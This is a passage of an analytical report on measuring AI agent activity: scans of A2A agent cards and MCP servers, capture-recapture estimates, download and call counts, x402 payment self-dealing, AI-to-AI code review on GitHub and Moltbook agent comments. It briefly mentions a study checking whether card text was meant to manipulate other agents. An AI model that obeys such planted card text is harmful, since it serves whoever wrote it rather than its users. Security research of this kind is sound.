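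Some of the other cards may have combined both formats, since a server that supports both versions can publish a card with fields for each. Lane doesn't explain how his validator graded such cards. At least 32 cards had a top-level url but no top-level protocolVersion, so they didn't match either version exactly. Publishers may have picked up the mixture from guides such as specification.website, which lists the version 1.0 fields correctly but also calls for a top-level protocolVersion and for a method name that version 1.0 replaced.

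A few of the faults are errors under any version. Twelve cards gave their skills in a form other than a list, and one had no name. Lane is probably right that many cards were in poor shape, but his figure of ten isn't a usable count of those that conform to version 1.0.

The stricter check in the November study may also exclude agents that current clients can use. In the forum post's tests, a version 1.0 client worked with a version 0.3 server without any special settings, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues would have discarded a card in the older format. Their 310 is best read as the number of cards that meet version 1.0, and current clients may be able to reach more agents than that on those domains. To count reachable agents, a validator should accept either format, as the one described in Lumar's *A2A agent card* does.

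### What can be behind a valid card

A valid card shows that someone published a well-formed file, but the service it describes may not use AI. The test server in *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* has a version 1.0 card with all eight required fields, but its "agent" is a few lines of Python that reply "Hello from A2A Agent" to every message. specification.website also publishes a card, and the service it describes provides the same search and page-fetching functions as the site's MCP server.

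Lane found the same thing among the ten cards that passed his check. The card from Pydantic, a software company, leads to an MCP server, as does the one from Phish.in, an archive of live recordings by the band Phish. He thinks companies use agent cards, whether or not they use A2A, because the cards are the best-known way to publish a machine-readable description. An agent that follows one of these cards reaches a tool, which may not contain any AI.

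A card can also give an address that doesn't work. specification.website lists this among the common mistakes, and a scanner that only reads cards would still count those agents. The scanner could send each agent a test message, but this might cost the owner money or set off a real action. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judged what the cards contained, including whether the text was meant to manipulate other agents, but did not test how the agents behaved.

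### The 285 agents of December 2025

An earlier and widely repeated count comes from TrendAI, a brand of the security company Trend Micro. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, reports 285 A2A agents "in the wild as of December 2025". The later figure of 310 is 9% higher, but the two counts can't show how much the number of public agents grew over most of a year, because TrendAI's report doesn't explain how its researchers found the agents or which hosts they tried. For two other kinds of AI software, it names Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, as the source.

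The report also leaves unclear whether all 285 were online at once. Many went online and offline from day to day, which the researchers take as a sign that developers were still testing them. If 285 is the total seen over several months, fewer would have been online on any given day. A single scan, like the November study's, would have missed any agent that was offline at the time.

The text of TrendAI's report describes most of the agents as travel assistants, but its industry table puts only 25 of the 285 (9%) under "Customer service/Travel". The table's four industries total 69 agents, so the report gives no industry for the other 216.

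### Counting MCP servers

Researchers scanned for MCP servers by checking which ones responded to the protocol. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, built a program that opens an MCP connection and requests lists of the server's tools, data sources and prompt templates, without running any of the tools. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services at 8,758 network addresses on 28 April 2026, and over 21,000 services by 6 May.

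That is a rise of at least 68% in eight days, but much of it may have come from finding servers that were already there, because Censys had been scanning for only four days at the time of the first count. To measure how fast people were setting up new servers, Censys would need to compare counts taken after its scanner had covered everything it could reach.

The number of services is also larger than the number of distinct products. One network address had 177 services and another had 141, probably because each was a gateway to many servers. Censys compared the names of the tools on each service and found 6,043 services with a unique set. Another 5,336 shared their set with at least one other service, and 1,141 advertised no tools, data or prompts at all. Since at least two services have each shared set, there can be no more than about 8,700 different sets. One group of 319 services had identical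 tools under the names of different local areas. These should probably be one entry in a count of products, but all 319 belong in a count of places an agent could connect to.

Some servers may be honeypots, fake systems that security researchers set up to attract attackers. One that Censys found was most likely a honeypot. It was presented as a company's production server, with what looked like secret keys on 18 hosts. Well-made honeypots are hard to tell from real servers, so their share of the 12,520 is unknown.

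The servers that matter for AI-to-AI interaction are those with an AI system behind them. Censys sorted services by the names of their tools and put 128, about 1%, in a category for agent frameworks and coordination between agents. But 362 services reported their name as LangGraph, a framework for building agents, so the category clearly misses some. More than half of all services fitted none of Censys's categories, and a tool's name doesn't show whether the tool uses a language model.

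A few months earlier, TrendAI had found far fewer servers. Its count was 1,467, nearly three times its own first count. Girnus and colleagues report that 1,227 of them, or 84%, still used a connection method that MCP's maintainers had deprecated. In Censys's data, 89% of services reported the March 2025 version of MCP, which introduced improved connection methods. Most operators may have upgraded within months, but it seems more likely that the two companies' scans reached different kinds of servers. If so, the difference between TrendAI's 1,467 and Censys's 12,520 doesn't measure growth.

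A 2025 crawl of marketplaces, the online directories where developers list MCP servers, collected 17,630 entries. Only 8,401 of them (48%) were valid, so the raw total overstates the number of working projects. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They can't be added to Censys's total, because a listing usually describes software that people can install, which may have no running copies or thousands on private laptops that no scanner can reach.

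### What scans miss

A company may publish its agent on a subdomain and have no card on its main domain. Lane's list included subdomains that appeared in the APIs.io catalogue, but the November study covered only registered domains. Intruder, a security company, found subdomains for its survey of exposed AI services in Certificate Transparency logs, the public records of the certificates that websites use for encryption. It picked names that began with "ai" or "llm" or were linked to popular AI software, and collected just over 2 million hosts. The same method would help find agents, but only those on subdomains with predictable names.

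A scanner can reach the right machine and still miss a service if it doesn't send the right request. Of the MCP services that Censys found, 4,823 (38.5%) answered only requests that included the correct host name, so a scan using numerical addresses alone would have missed them. A scanner may also miss a card that isn't in the standard folder, such as the version 1.0 card described in *A2A Protocol*, the documentation of Vectara, a company that sells AI agents.

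Private networks are probably a larger gap, since a company's internal agents don't answer requests from outside. Censys notes that MCP servers generally belong on a user's own machine or inside a trusted network. Some of the thousands of open servers it found therefore shouldn't have been open, and we can't infer much from their number about how many servers run where scans can't reach them.

Agents can also find one another through a cloud platform's registry. Google Cloud's Agent Registry lets customers upload agent cards and makes the agents' skills searchable. Gemini Enterprise, another Google product, keeps its own copy of each card a customer registers. An outside scanner can't search a customer's registry, and Ghumare points out that A2A has no standard registry to serve as a common list.

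Logins hide some agents completely and others in part. Under A2A, an agent can publish a basic card for everyone and show a fuller one only to callers who have logged in. A scan would count that agent but might miss some of its skills. If the owner puts the basic card behind a login too, the scan misses the agent. This may also affect findings about security. None of the 285 agents that TrendAI found required callers to identify themselves, but the researchers may have had little chance of finding agents that did.

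### Estimating the agents that two scans both missed

Two incomplete scans can sometimes give an estimate of how many agents neither of them found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If the second catch includes a fifth of the marked fish, it probably contains about a fifth of all the fish.

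Suppose that scan A finds 300 agents, scan B finds 200, and 60 appear in both. Scan B has found 60 of scan A's 300, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all agents, its 200 imply a total of 1,000. As a formula,

N = a × b / m

where N is the estimated total, a and b are the numbers found by each scan, and m is the number found by both. The two scans together found 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different agents, so about 560 remain unseen. With these numbers, the 95% range for the total is roughly 800 to 1,200. A smaller overlap makes the estimate much less certain. If the scans shared only six agents, the formula would give 10,000, and losing one of the six would raise it to 12,000.

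The method assumes that an agent found in one scan is no more or less likely than any other agent to appear in the other scan. It also assumes that the set of agents stays the same between scans and that the researcher can recognise an agent found twice. In each row of this table, the true total is 1,000 agents, of which scan A finds 300 and scan B finds 200.

| What happens | Agents in both scans, on average | Estimated total |
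|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 60 | 1,000 |
| 600 agents are on hosts that neither scan tries | 150 | 400 |
| New agents replace half of the old ones between scans | 30 | 2,000 |
| The researcher fails to recognise a third of the matches | 40 | 1,500 |
| Each scan accepts a different card version, and only 100 cards suit both | 20 | About 3,000 |

The second row is the most worrying because nothing in the data would reveal the error. With 150 agents in common, the scans would seem to have covered most of what exists, and the researcher would be confident in a total that was 60% too low. Milder forms of this error are common because well-known companies are easier to find by almost any method, so they tend to appear in both scans, which lowers the estimate.

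The scans by Lane and by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues would be poorly suited to this calculation, even if someone matched their results. They took place at different times and used different versions of the format, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. Both also favoured companies with an established public website, which would make the estimate too low, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

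A better test would use two lists of hosts from unrelated sources, such as certificate records and links that developers post in public code. The researchers would scan both in the same week, request both file names and accept both card formats. They would also need a rule for matching agents that have several addresses. The estimate would cover only agents that could have appeared on at least one of the lists, so it would leave out agents on private networks even if the two scans overlapped heavily.

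## Measuring use of agent protocols through downloads, logs and payments

Scans show which agents are available, but not whether anyone uses them. Researchers have measured both publication and use of llms.txt, a file that gives language models a short guide to a website, and found a very large gap between the two. Like an agent card, the file sits at a fixed address. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that Originality.ai, a company that detects AI-written text, analysed 3 million sites and found 4,088 of these files in June 2025 and 36,120 in May 2026, almost nine times as many.

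Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, found that 97% of about 38,000 llms.txt files received no requests in May 2026. The files were on sites that use the analytics service of Ahrefs, a search marketing company. The remaining files received about 22,000 requests in total. Tools that check or study llms.txt files made 12% of these requests, and AI agents and the crawlers that serve them made 10.5%, or about one request for every 16 files published. The 97% figure may be somewhat too high, because Linehan doesn't explain how Ahrefs obtained complete server logs for every site, and a site with missing logs would look like a site with no requests. The figure also may not apply to the files Originality.ai counted, because the two studies used different samples.

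Nobody has published a similar log study for agent cards. The evidence that people use MCP and A2A comes instead from lists of supporters, download counts, call logs and payment records.

### Supporting organisations and GitHub stars

In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced that more than 150 organisations supported A2A, up from just over 50 a year earlier. The announcement doesn't define "supporting" or mention any obligation to run an agent, publish a card or accept calls. Some supporters, such as Microsoft and AWS, have done substantial work to add A2A to the platforms on which their customers build agents. This makes A2A available to those customers but doesn't show how many use it.

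The main A2A code repository has 22,000 GitHub stars, according to the same announcement. A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can add without installing anything, and it usually stays after the user has lost interest. MCP's collection of ready-made servers had 89,450 stars in August 2026, according to veda.ng (2026). Comparing the two counts is not very informative, because the A2A repository mainly describes a protocol, while the MCP repository offers software that people can run immediately.

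### Software downloads

Developers usually add MCP or A2A to a program by installing a software kit. Most kits come from two public registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, which record a download each time a computer fetches a copy. For the 30 days to 9 August 2026, veda.ng reported 328 million downloads of MCP's Python kit, 198 million of its JavaScript kit and 14 million of A2A's Python kit. For a different 30-day period, pepy.tech's *a2a-sdk* (2026) gives 14.7 million downloads of the A2A kit.

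MCP's downloads grew from 97 million a month in December 2025 (Soria Parra, *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025) to more than 400 million by late July 2026 (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

Many of these downloads may not come from new users. Many software teams automatically test every change to their code, often on a fresh machine that installs each component again. A team that runs 200 such tests a day could generate 6,000 downloads in a month without gaining a new user. Bundling also raises the count, because the major AI companies include the MCP kit in some of their own developer software. People who install that software download the kit whether or not they intend to use it.

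Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* (2026) overlooks this when it divides 67 million monthly downloads of MCP servers by about 50 million developers worldwide and concludes that a single developer downloads more than one a month. The same calculation gives an implausible figure of about ten MCP kit installs per developer for the month to 9 August.

Automated builds inflate the download totals for both protocols, so the ratio between them is more useful than either total. MCP's Python kit had about 23 times as many downloads as A2A's, though this ratio is only a rough guide because bundling may affect MCP more. On npm, veda.ng found 803 downloads for a package called "a2a", which makes the gap look far wider, but the A2A project publishes its official JavaScript kit under a different name.

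Downloads of individual MCP servers are better evidence of what people want agents to do than counts of published tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers and matched 3,854 of the servers to download records. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, were 36% of published tools but 65% of those downloaded. Tools for open-ended environments, such as a web browser, were 14% of published tools but 45% of those downloaded.

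Stein calls downloads a proxy for use, because a server can be installed once and then called a million times or never. Some heavily used servers need no download, so the registries don't record, for instance, when someone connects a ready-made service to Claude's website. To test the proxy, Stein compared downloads with use counts for January to August 2025 from Smithery, a directory through which people connect to MCP servers. Software and other IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of uses on Smithery, so downloads seem to modestly overrepresent developers.

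### Calls recorded by platforms

A company that runs an MCP server, or a gateway through which many agents reach their tools, can log each call, but few companies publish the totals. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls through OpenAI in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, but doesn't give the number of calls in either month. It also reports that Resend, an email-sending service, received more than a million MCP calls in a single month.

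A 98-fold rise is hard to interpret without the starting number. dbt Labs (2026), which makes software for preparing data, published call counts for its MCP documentation tools: 338 in March 2026 (the launch month), 1,113 in April and 6,774 in the first 14 days of May. The May figure is 20 times the March figure but still only about 480 calls a day. OpenAI's volume is presumably much larger, but it can't be calculated from the published ratio alone.

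Call counts measure use much more closely than downloads do, but they can also rise without any more work getting done. An agent may retry a failed call, get stuck in a loop, or make 30 small calls where a better-designed tool would need one. Developers' tests also appear in the log unless the company removes them. Call counts are most useful when reported with the number of accounts making the calls or the number of tasks completed.

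No cloud platform or gateway appears to have published a count of A2A calls. The Linux Foundation's announcement refers to "active production deployments" but gives no call count. Google, Microsoft and AWS could presumably count at least some of the calls on their own platforms. The missing count is the most important gap in the evidence on protocols, because A2A calls are much more likely than MCP calls to be received by an AI system.

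### How an x402 payment is made and recorded

Payments between programs are the only kind of agent-protocol use recorded on a public ledger. The main protocol for them is x402, named after the web status code 402 "Payment Required", which went almost unused for decades.

Suppose a program requests a forecast from a paid weather service. The service replies with code 402, a price of perhaps a tenth of a cent, and an address to pay. The program signs an authorisation to transfer that amount in USDC, a digital currency designed to stay worth one dollar, and resends the request with the authorisation attached. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network's fee. The service can then send the forecast. The blockchain permanently records the two addresses, the amount and the time, but not the request or whether the forecast arrived.

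*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that nothing in that record distinguishes an x402 payment from any other USDC transfer authorised in this way. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted only transfers submitted by known x402 facilitators. It covered Base, a blockchain developed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. This restriction lowered the number of transfers only from 140.3 million to 136.7 million, but it cut their value from $772 million to $44.1 million.

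*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a post by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, gives the widest published total. It reports 198.9 million payments on three blockchains from May 2025 to September 2026, worth $52.7 million, or about 26 cents each on average.

Most of the payments on Base took place in 2025. Ling and colleagues counted only 25.3 million there from 1 January to 23 June 2026, or about 145,500 a day. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.6 million payments over 30 days, or about 388,000 a day, in data collected on 3 August. Those payments were worth only $639,049 in total.

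Ling and colleagues traced a jump of about 395,000 payments a day on 9 June to a single payer and a single recipient. If the pair remained active into July, their payments could account for most of the difference, so it may not reflect a recovery in demand. Jin and colleagues describe "an active payment market" but did not screen out flows of this kind.

### Separating purchases from self-dealing

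An operator can pay itself through x402 at almost no cost, because the money comes back and the facilitator covers the network fee. Ling and colleagues put the fees for all 136.7 million payments at about $356,000, and a second estimate based on a larger sample was $143,000. Operators also have a reason to pay themselves, since public sites rank x402 services by number of payments and some digital tokens are marketed on their volume. On 1 January 2026, the largest facilitator began charging for each payment, and the number of payments began its largest sustained fall. BeInCrypto (2026), using figures from the analytics company Artemis, also reports a fall, from about 731,000 payments a day in December to 57,000 in February.

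The usual signs of fake trading don't work well for agent payments. Thousands of identical trades at regular intervals would be suspicious on a stock exchange, but a legitimate agent that checks a price every minute produces the same pattern. Ling and colleagues instead looked up who had first funded each paying address, grouped addresses that shared an unusual funder or a telling pattern in their names, and checked whether payments left the group.

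One funder supplied $40 or $50 to each of 337 addresses in the group behind a service called lnpay. These addresses made 31.6 million payments to one central address and none to an outside seller. The central address received $415,765 and returned 98% of it to the funder. Counting each address as a customer would give lnpay hundreds of customers, even though the same funder supplied all 337 addresses.

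| Where the money went | Share of payments on Base | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same address, or around a fully closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another address in the same linked group, with some money leaving the group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To an address outside any group linked to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Only the first row is proven to be empty activity. Almost all of its payments came from three addresses that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. The second row, which includes lnpay, is less certain because a company that holds digital wallets for its customers' agents would also fund many addresses from one account. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such payments still can't count as independent purchases. The third row may include self-dealing between addresses that they failed to link.

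They conclude that genuine purchases were worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is very cautious because it counts only the payments in the third row that reached services listed in Coinbase's x402 catalogue. Even the upper figure, the total of the last two rows, is less than half of the headline value.

Hodge used simpler filters, removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This left $25.6 million of the $52.7 million. The last two filters appear to count addresses, in which case lnpay, with 337 payers, would have passed both. The ten-buyer rule would also remove a real but specialised seller with nine customers.

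Artemis's own filter labelled an average of 64% of x402 transactions as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* (2026). Artemis keeps the details secret so that projects can't evade the filter, but this also means that outsiders can't check it.

### Whether the buyer and seller are agents

A genuine purchase may still not involve an agent, because anyone can write an ordinary script that pays through x402, and its payments look the same on the ledger as an agent's. Hodge used two tests to try to bound the agents' share. The looser test accepts any payer whose payments average under a dollar and vary in size. The stricter one also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer has either bought from more than one seller or joined a public registry of agents. Of the screened value, 7.5% passed the looser test and 0.6% passed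 the stricter one, or roughly $1.9 million and $150,000 over the whole period.

These limits depend on the assumption that agents buy from several services at different prices and scripts don't. Hodge admits that an agent built to buy one thing repeatedly would fail both tests. A script that does vary its purchases could pass them, so the true share might be above or below the range.

Ling and colleagues found that the catalogue-service payers they couldn't tie to any group were much more active at some hours of the day than at others, while self-paying and closed-group addresses were almost equally active at all hours. The daily pattern suggests that people's requests or working hours drive many of the purchases, though it doesn't show whether an agent or a script made the payment.

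There is even less evidence about sellers. Ling and colleagues report that almost all payments run one way, from payers to a few central addresses, with hardly any sign of addresses buying from and selling to one another. This is evidence against the popular idea that agents trade among themselves, but it doesn't rule out AI sellers, because an agent that sells translations might never need to buy anything. Hodge found that AI and agent services were one of the main categories of identifiable seller, but a service in that category may provide data for agents without using a model itself.

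Jin and colleagues counted 84,314 sellers, five for every buyer, but they counted any address that received a payment as a seller. Coinbase's catalogue had 25,163 listings for Base in June, but these used only 811 distinct receiving addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. These are few enough that a researcher could check by hand which services have an AI system behind them. Combined with Hodge's tests for buyers, this could give a first rough estimate of how many x402 purchases have an AI at both ends.

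## Counting exchanges where both sides can be identified

An x402 payment record gives two addresses, and a researcher has to work out whether an AI controls either one. Public code hosting is a rare setting where the record often identifies an AI on each side. GitHub, the largest host, shows who proposed and who reviewed each change to a public project, and many AI coding tools label their own work.

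### How a pull request records its author and reviewers

Suppose an AI agent fixes a crash in a calendar app. It edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and opens a pull request to ask the project's maintainers to merge the edits into the main version. The pull request has a number and a description, and it shows every changed line. Reviewers, who may be people or AI tools, comment on particular lines and can approve the change or ask the author to revise it. A maintainer then merges the pull request or closes it. GitHub records the account name and time for each step.

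The account name doesn't always identify the author. Some agents have their own accounts, but others use the account of the person who runs them and are identified only by a line of text in the description.

### Matching AI authors with AI reviewers

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Niruthiha Selvanayagam and Taher Ghaleb used these labels to match pull request authors with reviewers across public GitHub. They started with CodAGE, Ghaleb's dataset of coding agents' activity, drawn from a public archive of GitHub events. Their copy covered 1 January 2024 to 15 April 2026.

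A broad first pass found 4,563,819 pull requests that an agent might have written. It accepted weak evidence, such as a branch name beginning with "codex/", which any user can type. The second pass required either a body signature or an account signature. A body signature is text that the agent adds, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author or a link to a Codex page. An account signature is a login that only the vendor controls, like the one Devin uses. This pass excluded 1,733,535 candidates (38%), nearly all of which had only a branch name as evidence, and left 2,830,284 agent-authored pull requests.

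The same rules removed almost none of the 4.1 million AI reviews, because the major AI reviewers post from their vendors' accounts. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb then joined the two lists by project name and pull request number. For example, a pull request with a Codex signature in its description and a review from Copilot's account counted as a cross-product case.

As noted earlier, 8.8% of agent-authored pull requests (248,641) had an AI review. Of these, 208,145 had a same-product review and 45,269 (1.6% of all agent-authored pull requests) had a cross-product one, including 4,773 that had both. The two products belonged to the same company in only 117 of the cross-product cases, so nearly all of them were also cross-vendor.

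Cross-product cases rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third, and same-product cases rose from 40 to 57,080. Many of the agents first appeared in early 2025, so the starting figures were bound to be small. Because these are counts rather than rates, they would also have risen steeply if AI tools had reviewed a constant share of a fast-growing amount of agent-written code. The archive's data for the fourth quarter were incomplete, so the series doesn't show whether growth continued after September.

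A one-sided count would be misleading here because it would treat all 4.1 million reviews as AI-to-AI interaction. The matched pull requests contain about 255,000 pairs of author and reviewer. Even if every pair had produced five reviews, they would account for less than a third of the total. The other reviews were of code with no identified AI author, and people probably wrote much of that code.

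### Which products review which

The split between same-product and cross-product review varies enormously from one author to another.

| Product that wrote the code | Cross-product | Same-product | Same-product share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 7,515 | 166,442 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 31,601 | 37,247 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 1,171 | 3,811 | 76.5% |
| Cursor | 2,309 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 2,042 | 10 | 0.5% |
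| Amazon Q | 48 | 535 | 91.8% |
| Google Jules | 478 | 0 | 0% |
| Sweep AI | 100 | 100 | 50.0% |

Copilot accounts for 80% of same-product cases. Excluding code written by Copilot, cross-product cases would make up about 48% of the total instead of 18%. The finding that AI products mostly review their own work therefore largely reflects Copilot, which belongs to GitHub and both writes and reviews code. Jules does no reviewing in this data, so any AI review of its code has to come from another product.

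Codex wrote 70% of the cross-product pull requests. The most common pairing by far was Codex as author and Copilot as reviewer, with 18,114 of 47,259 cross-product pairs. Since Copilot has long offered OpenAI's models, some of these pairs may have had closely related models on both sides.

Where both times were available, the median wait for the first AI review was 1.2 minutes in cross-product pairs and 4.7 minutes in same-product pairs. These short waits suggest that many reviews start automatically once a maintainer has installed the reviewer. The difference between the medians means little, because Copilot is a slow reviewer and dominates the same-product group, and only 32% of same-product pairs had usable times.

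### Why the counts are minimums but the percentages are not

Missing labels can only lower the count. An agent may leave no signature, a user may delete it, or GitHub may drop it when a maintainer combines several edits into one. The data also excludes private projects. The true number of agent-authored pull requests with an AI review is therefore at least 248,641, as long as copied or quoted signatures cause few false matches.

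A percentage can be too high or too low, because unlabeled cases are left out of the denominator as well as the numerator. Suppose agents write 100 pull requests and AI tools review ten of them, but only 50 of the 100 carry a signature. The true rate is 10%. The measured rate is 20% if all ten reviewed pull requests are among the 50 signed ones, and 4% if only two are.

The overall rate depends heavily on how many of the 1.7 million excluded candidates had an AI review. If none did, it would fall from 8.8% to 5.4% (248,641 out of 4,563,819), and the cross-product share would fall from 1.6% to 1.0%. If all did, the overall rate would be 43%. The upper figure is far-fetched, and some of the excluded pull requests are probably people's own work and belong in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Since AI reviewers are easy to identify by account, someone could narrow the range by checking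 which of the excluded pull requests they reviewed. That would still miss any agent's work that had neither a signature nor a telltale branch name.

### A much higher share in popular projects

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. They report that agents alone reviewed 58.8% of those that got any review. The text gives the share reviewed by both agents and people as 40.34%, but the paper's count of 4,034 out of 12,975 gives 31.1%. The 40.34% figure seems to be the count of 4,034 misprinted as a percentage.

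The 58.8% figure excludes the 20,621 pull requests with no recorded review. Adding them to the denominator lowers it to 22.7%. To compare it with the 8.8% figure, we also have to add the mixed reviews to the numerator, because Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted any pull request with an AI review, even if a person also reviewed it.

| Projects | Agent-authored pull requests reviewed by | Out of | Share |
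|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Agents alone: 7,625 | Those with any review: 12,975 | 58.8% |
| Popular | Agents alone: 7,625 | All: 33,596 | 22.7% |
| Popular | At least one agent: 11,659 | All: 33,596 | 34.7% |
| All public | At least one agent: 248,641 | All with a signature: 2,830,284 | 8.8% |
| All public | At least one agent: 248,641 | All candidates: 4,563,819 | 5.4% |

The denominator explains most of the gap between 58.8% and 8.8%, but 34.7% is still about four times 8.8%. The most likely reason is that popular projects more often have an AI reviewer installed, while many small projects have no reviewers at all. The rate varied widely even among popular projects. Agents reviewed 65% of agent-authored pull requests in projects that also supplied human-authored ones for comparison, and 22% in the remaining projects. Different definitions may explain a smaller part of the gap, since Duma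 and colleagues report no separate class for review bots without AI.

In the comparison projects, agents also reviewed 49% of the pull requests that people had written. Once installed, a review agent seems to comment on many pull requests, whoever wrote them. Much AI-to-AI review may therefore happen without anyone deciding that one AI should check another.

People are also often involved. On agent-authored pull requests, 28% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test. A reviewer's objection may therefore reach the agent that wrote the code only because a person passed it on.

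### Whether the author responds to the review

The author of a pull request may never respond to an AI reviewer's comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 established projects, each attached to one block of changed code. Agents started 155,397 of these conversations, but only 928 of those were about code that an agent had written. In 94% of the 928, the reviewer and the author were the same agent.

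The count of 928 is probably far too low. Zhong and colleagues identified who wrote code by account, so code that an agent submitted under its user's account would have counted as human-written. The same rule may have raised the same-agent share, because it over-represents agents with their own accounts, and two of these, Copilot and Devin, get most of their AI reviews from their own product.

More than 85% of the conversations that agents started ended without a reply. Still, 30.9% of the agent-on-agent conversations led directly to a related change that was kept in the merged code, compared with 47.6% when one person reviewed another's code. We can't treat 30.9% as the rate at which agents follow other agents' advice, because a person may have made the change. An agent may also have considered a comment and rightly ignored it.

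References between pull requests are another sign of response, since authors often link to earlier work that they build on or repair. Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix*, found 2,010 references to agent-authored pull requests. Only 88 came from another agent's work, of which 84 pointed to work by the same product and four to work by a different one. They examined 33,596 pull requests, apparently the same ones as Duma and colleagues, although they give the threshold for a popular project as 500 stars instead of 100.

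There are only 88 of these cases, but they are good evidence that agents respond to work produced by agents. In 46% of them, the later pull request directly fixed something in the earlier one.

The count of 88 depends heavily on who counts as the author. Khemissi and colleagues classed a reference as human if a person made it with an AI credited as co-author. They report that such cases make up 56.6% of the 1,922 human references in one place and 43.4% in another, or about 1,090 and 830 references. For Claude Code, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb accept a co-author credit as evidence that the agent wrote the pull request. A similar rule here would raise the agent-to-agent total from 88 to more than 900.

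### Moltbook and the difference between posting and responding

Unlike AIs in code review, the agents on Moltbook have no shared task to respond to. Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in themed communities. Most members use OpenClaw, a program that runs a personal agent on its owner's computer. The owner tells the agent to register, and the software wakes it at intervals to read the site and decide whether to post.

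*Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) combined three public copies of the site covering its first three weeks. The combined data contained 78,280 agent profiles, 800,730 posts and 3,530,443 comments, though only 22,651 agents had written comments. Only 5% of the comments were replies to other comments. The other 95% were directly under a post, and many had no visible connection to it. A traffic count would treat all 3.5 million comments as messages between AI systems.

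To measure that connection, they removed common words such as "the" and compared what was left:

J = words in both texts / different words in the two texts combined

For example, the invented post "My backup script deletes old logs at night" has six content words. The comment "The script deletes logs too early" shares three of them and adds one, so J is 3/7, or 0.43. The comment "Great insight, fellow agents" scores zero. Because two texts can share a word by chance, the researchers also scored each comment against ten random posts and subtracted the average. In a sample of about 50,000 pairs, 65% of comments shared no distinctive word with their post.

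The measure misses comments that make a relevant point in other words. "Test a restore before you rotate files" would also score zero against the backup post. Shekkizhar and Earle therefore repeated the comparison with text embeddings, which represent a passage's meaning as a list of numbers. Of the 56% of comments that shared no content words with their post, 29% were related to it in meaning. About 40% of all comments shared neither content words nor meaning with their post, so the 65% somewhat overstates how many were irrelevant.

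Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, gives another reason for caution. He collected 2.19 million posts over 61 days and found that 62.8% were short pieces of code that claimed units of a digital token, rather than conversation. These posts contain hardly any words for a comment to share, and they attracted 16.3% of all comments. If they attracted the same proportion in the earlier data, and none of those comments shared a distinctive word with the post, about 58% of the remaining comments would still share none.

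Ayan concludes that agents were reading the posts they commented on. On a scale where identical texts score 1, comments had an average similarity of 0.182 to their own post and 0.117 to a random one. But an average doesn't show how many comments were relevant. The average would also be 0.182 if 35% of comments scored about 0.30 and the other 65% were no more similar to their own post than to a random one. His result is therefore compatible with the 65% that Shekkizhar and Earle report.

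Much of the activity on Moltbook was co-presence, with AI systems posting side by side without responding to one another. If 35% of the 3.5 million comments responded to their post, there were about 1.2 million responses. Counting only comments in threads gives about 177,000. Threaded comments are better evidence of interaction, since 27% of them shared no content word with the comment they answered, compared with 56% of comments directly under posts. However, the agents that use threads may be the more capable ones.

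Back-and-forth exchange was even rarer. Ayan linked one agent to another whenever the first commented on the second's post, and only 2.7% of these links ran in both directions. Over half of all comments were under 0.16% of the posts, where a handful of bots left short stock replies.

### How far people steered the accounts

A comment on Moltbook may have been written by a person instead of an AI. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that a security flaw in the first days let people post as any agent, and that roughly 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site then claimed. Li used the timing of posts to separate agents acting on their own from those that people were prompting. OpenClaw activated its agents on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent that no one was prompting should post at fairly regular intervals.

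Li measured how regularly each account posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give about 0.1, while intervals of half an hour, one hour, half an hour and 22 hours give well over 1. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in two weeks, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear.

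The 15.3% figure is probably too low, because an agent that wakes every four hours but posts on a random half of those occasions would score about 0.7 and be placed in the unclear group, even if no human ever intervened.

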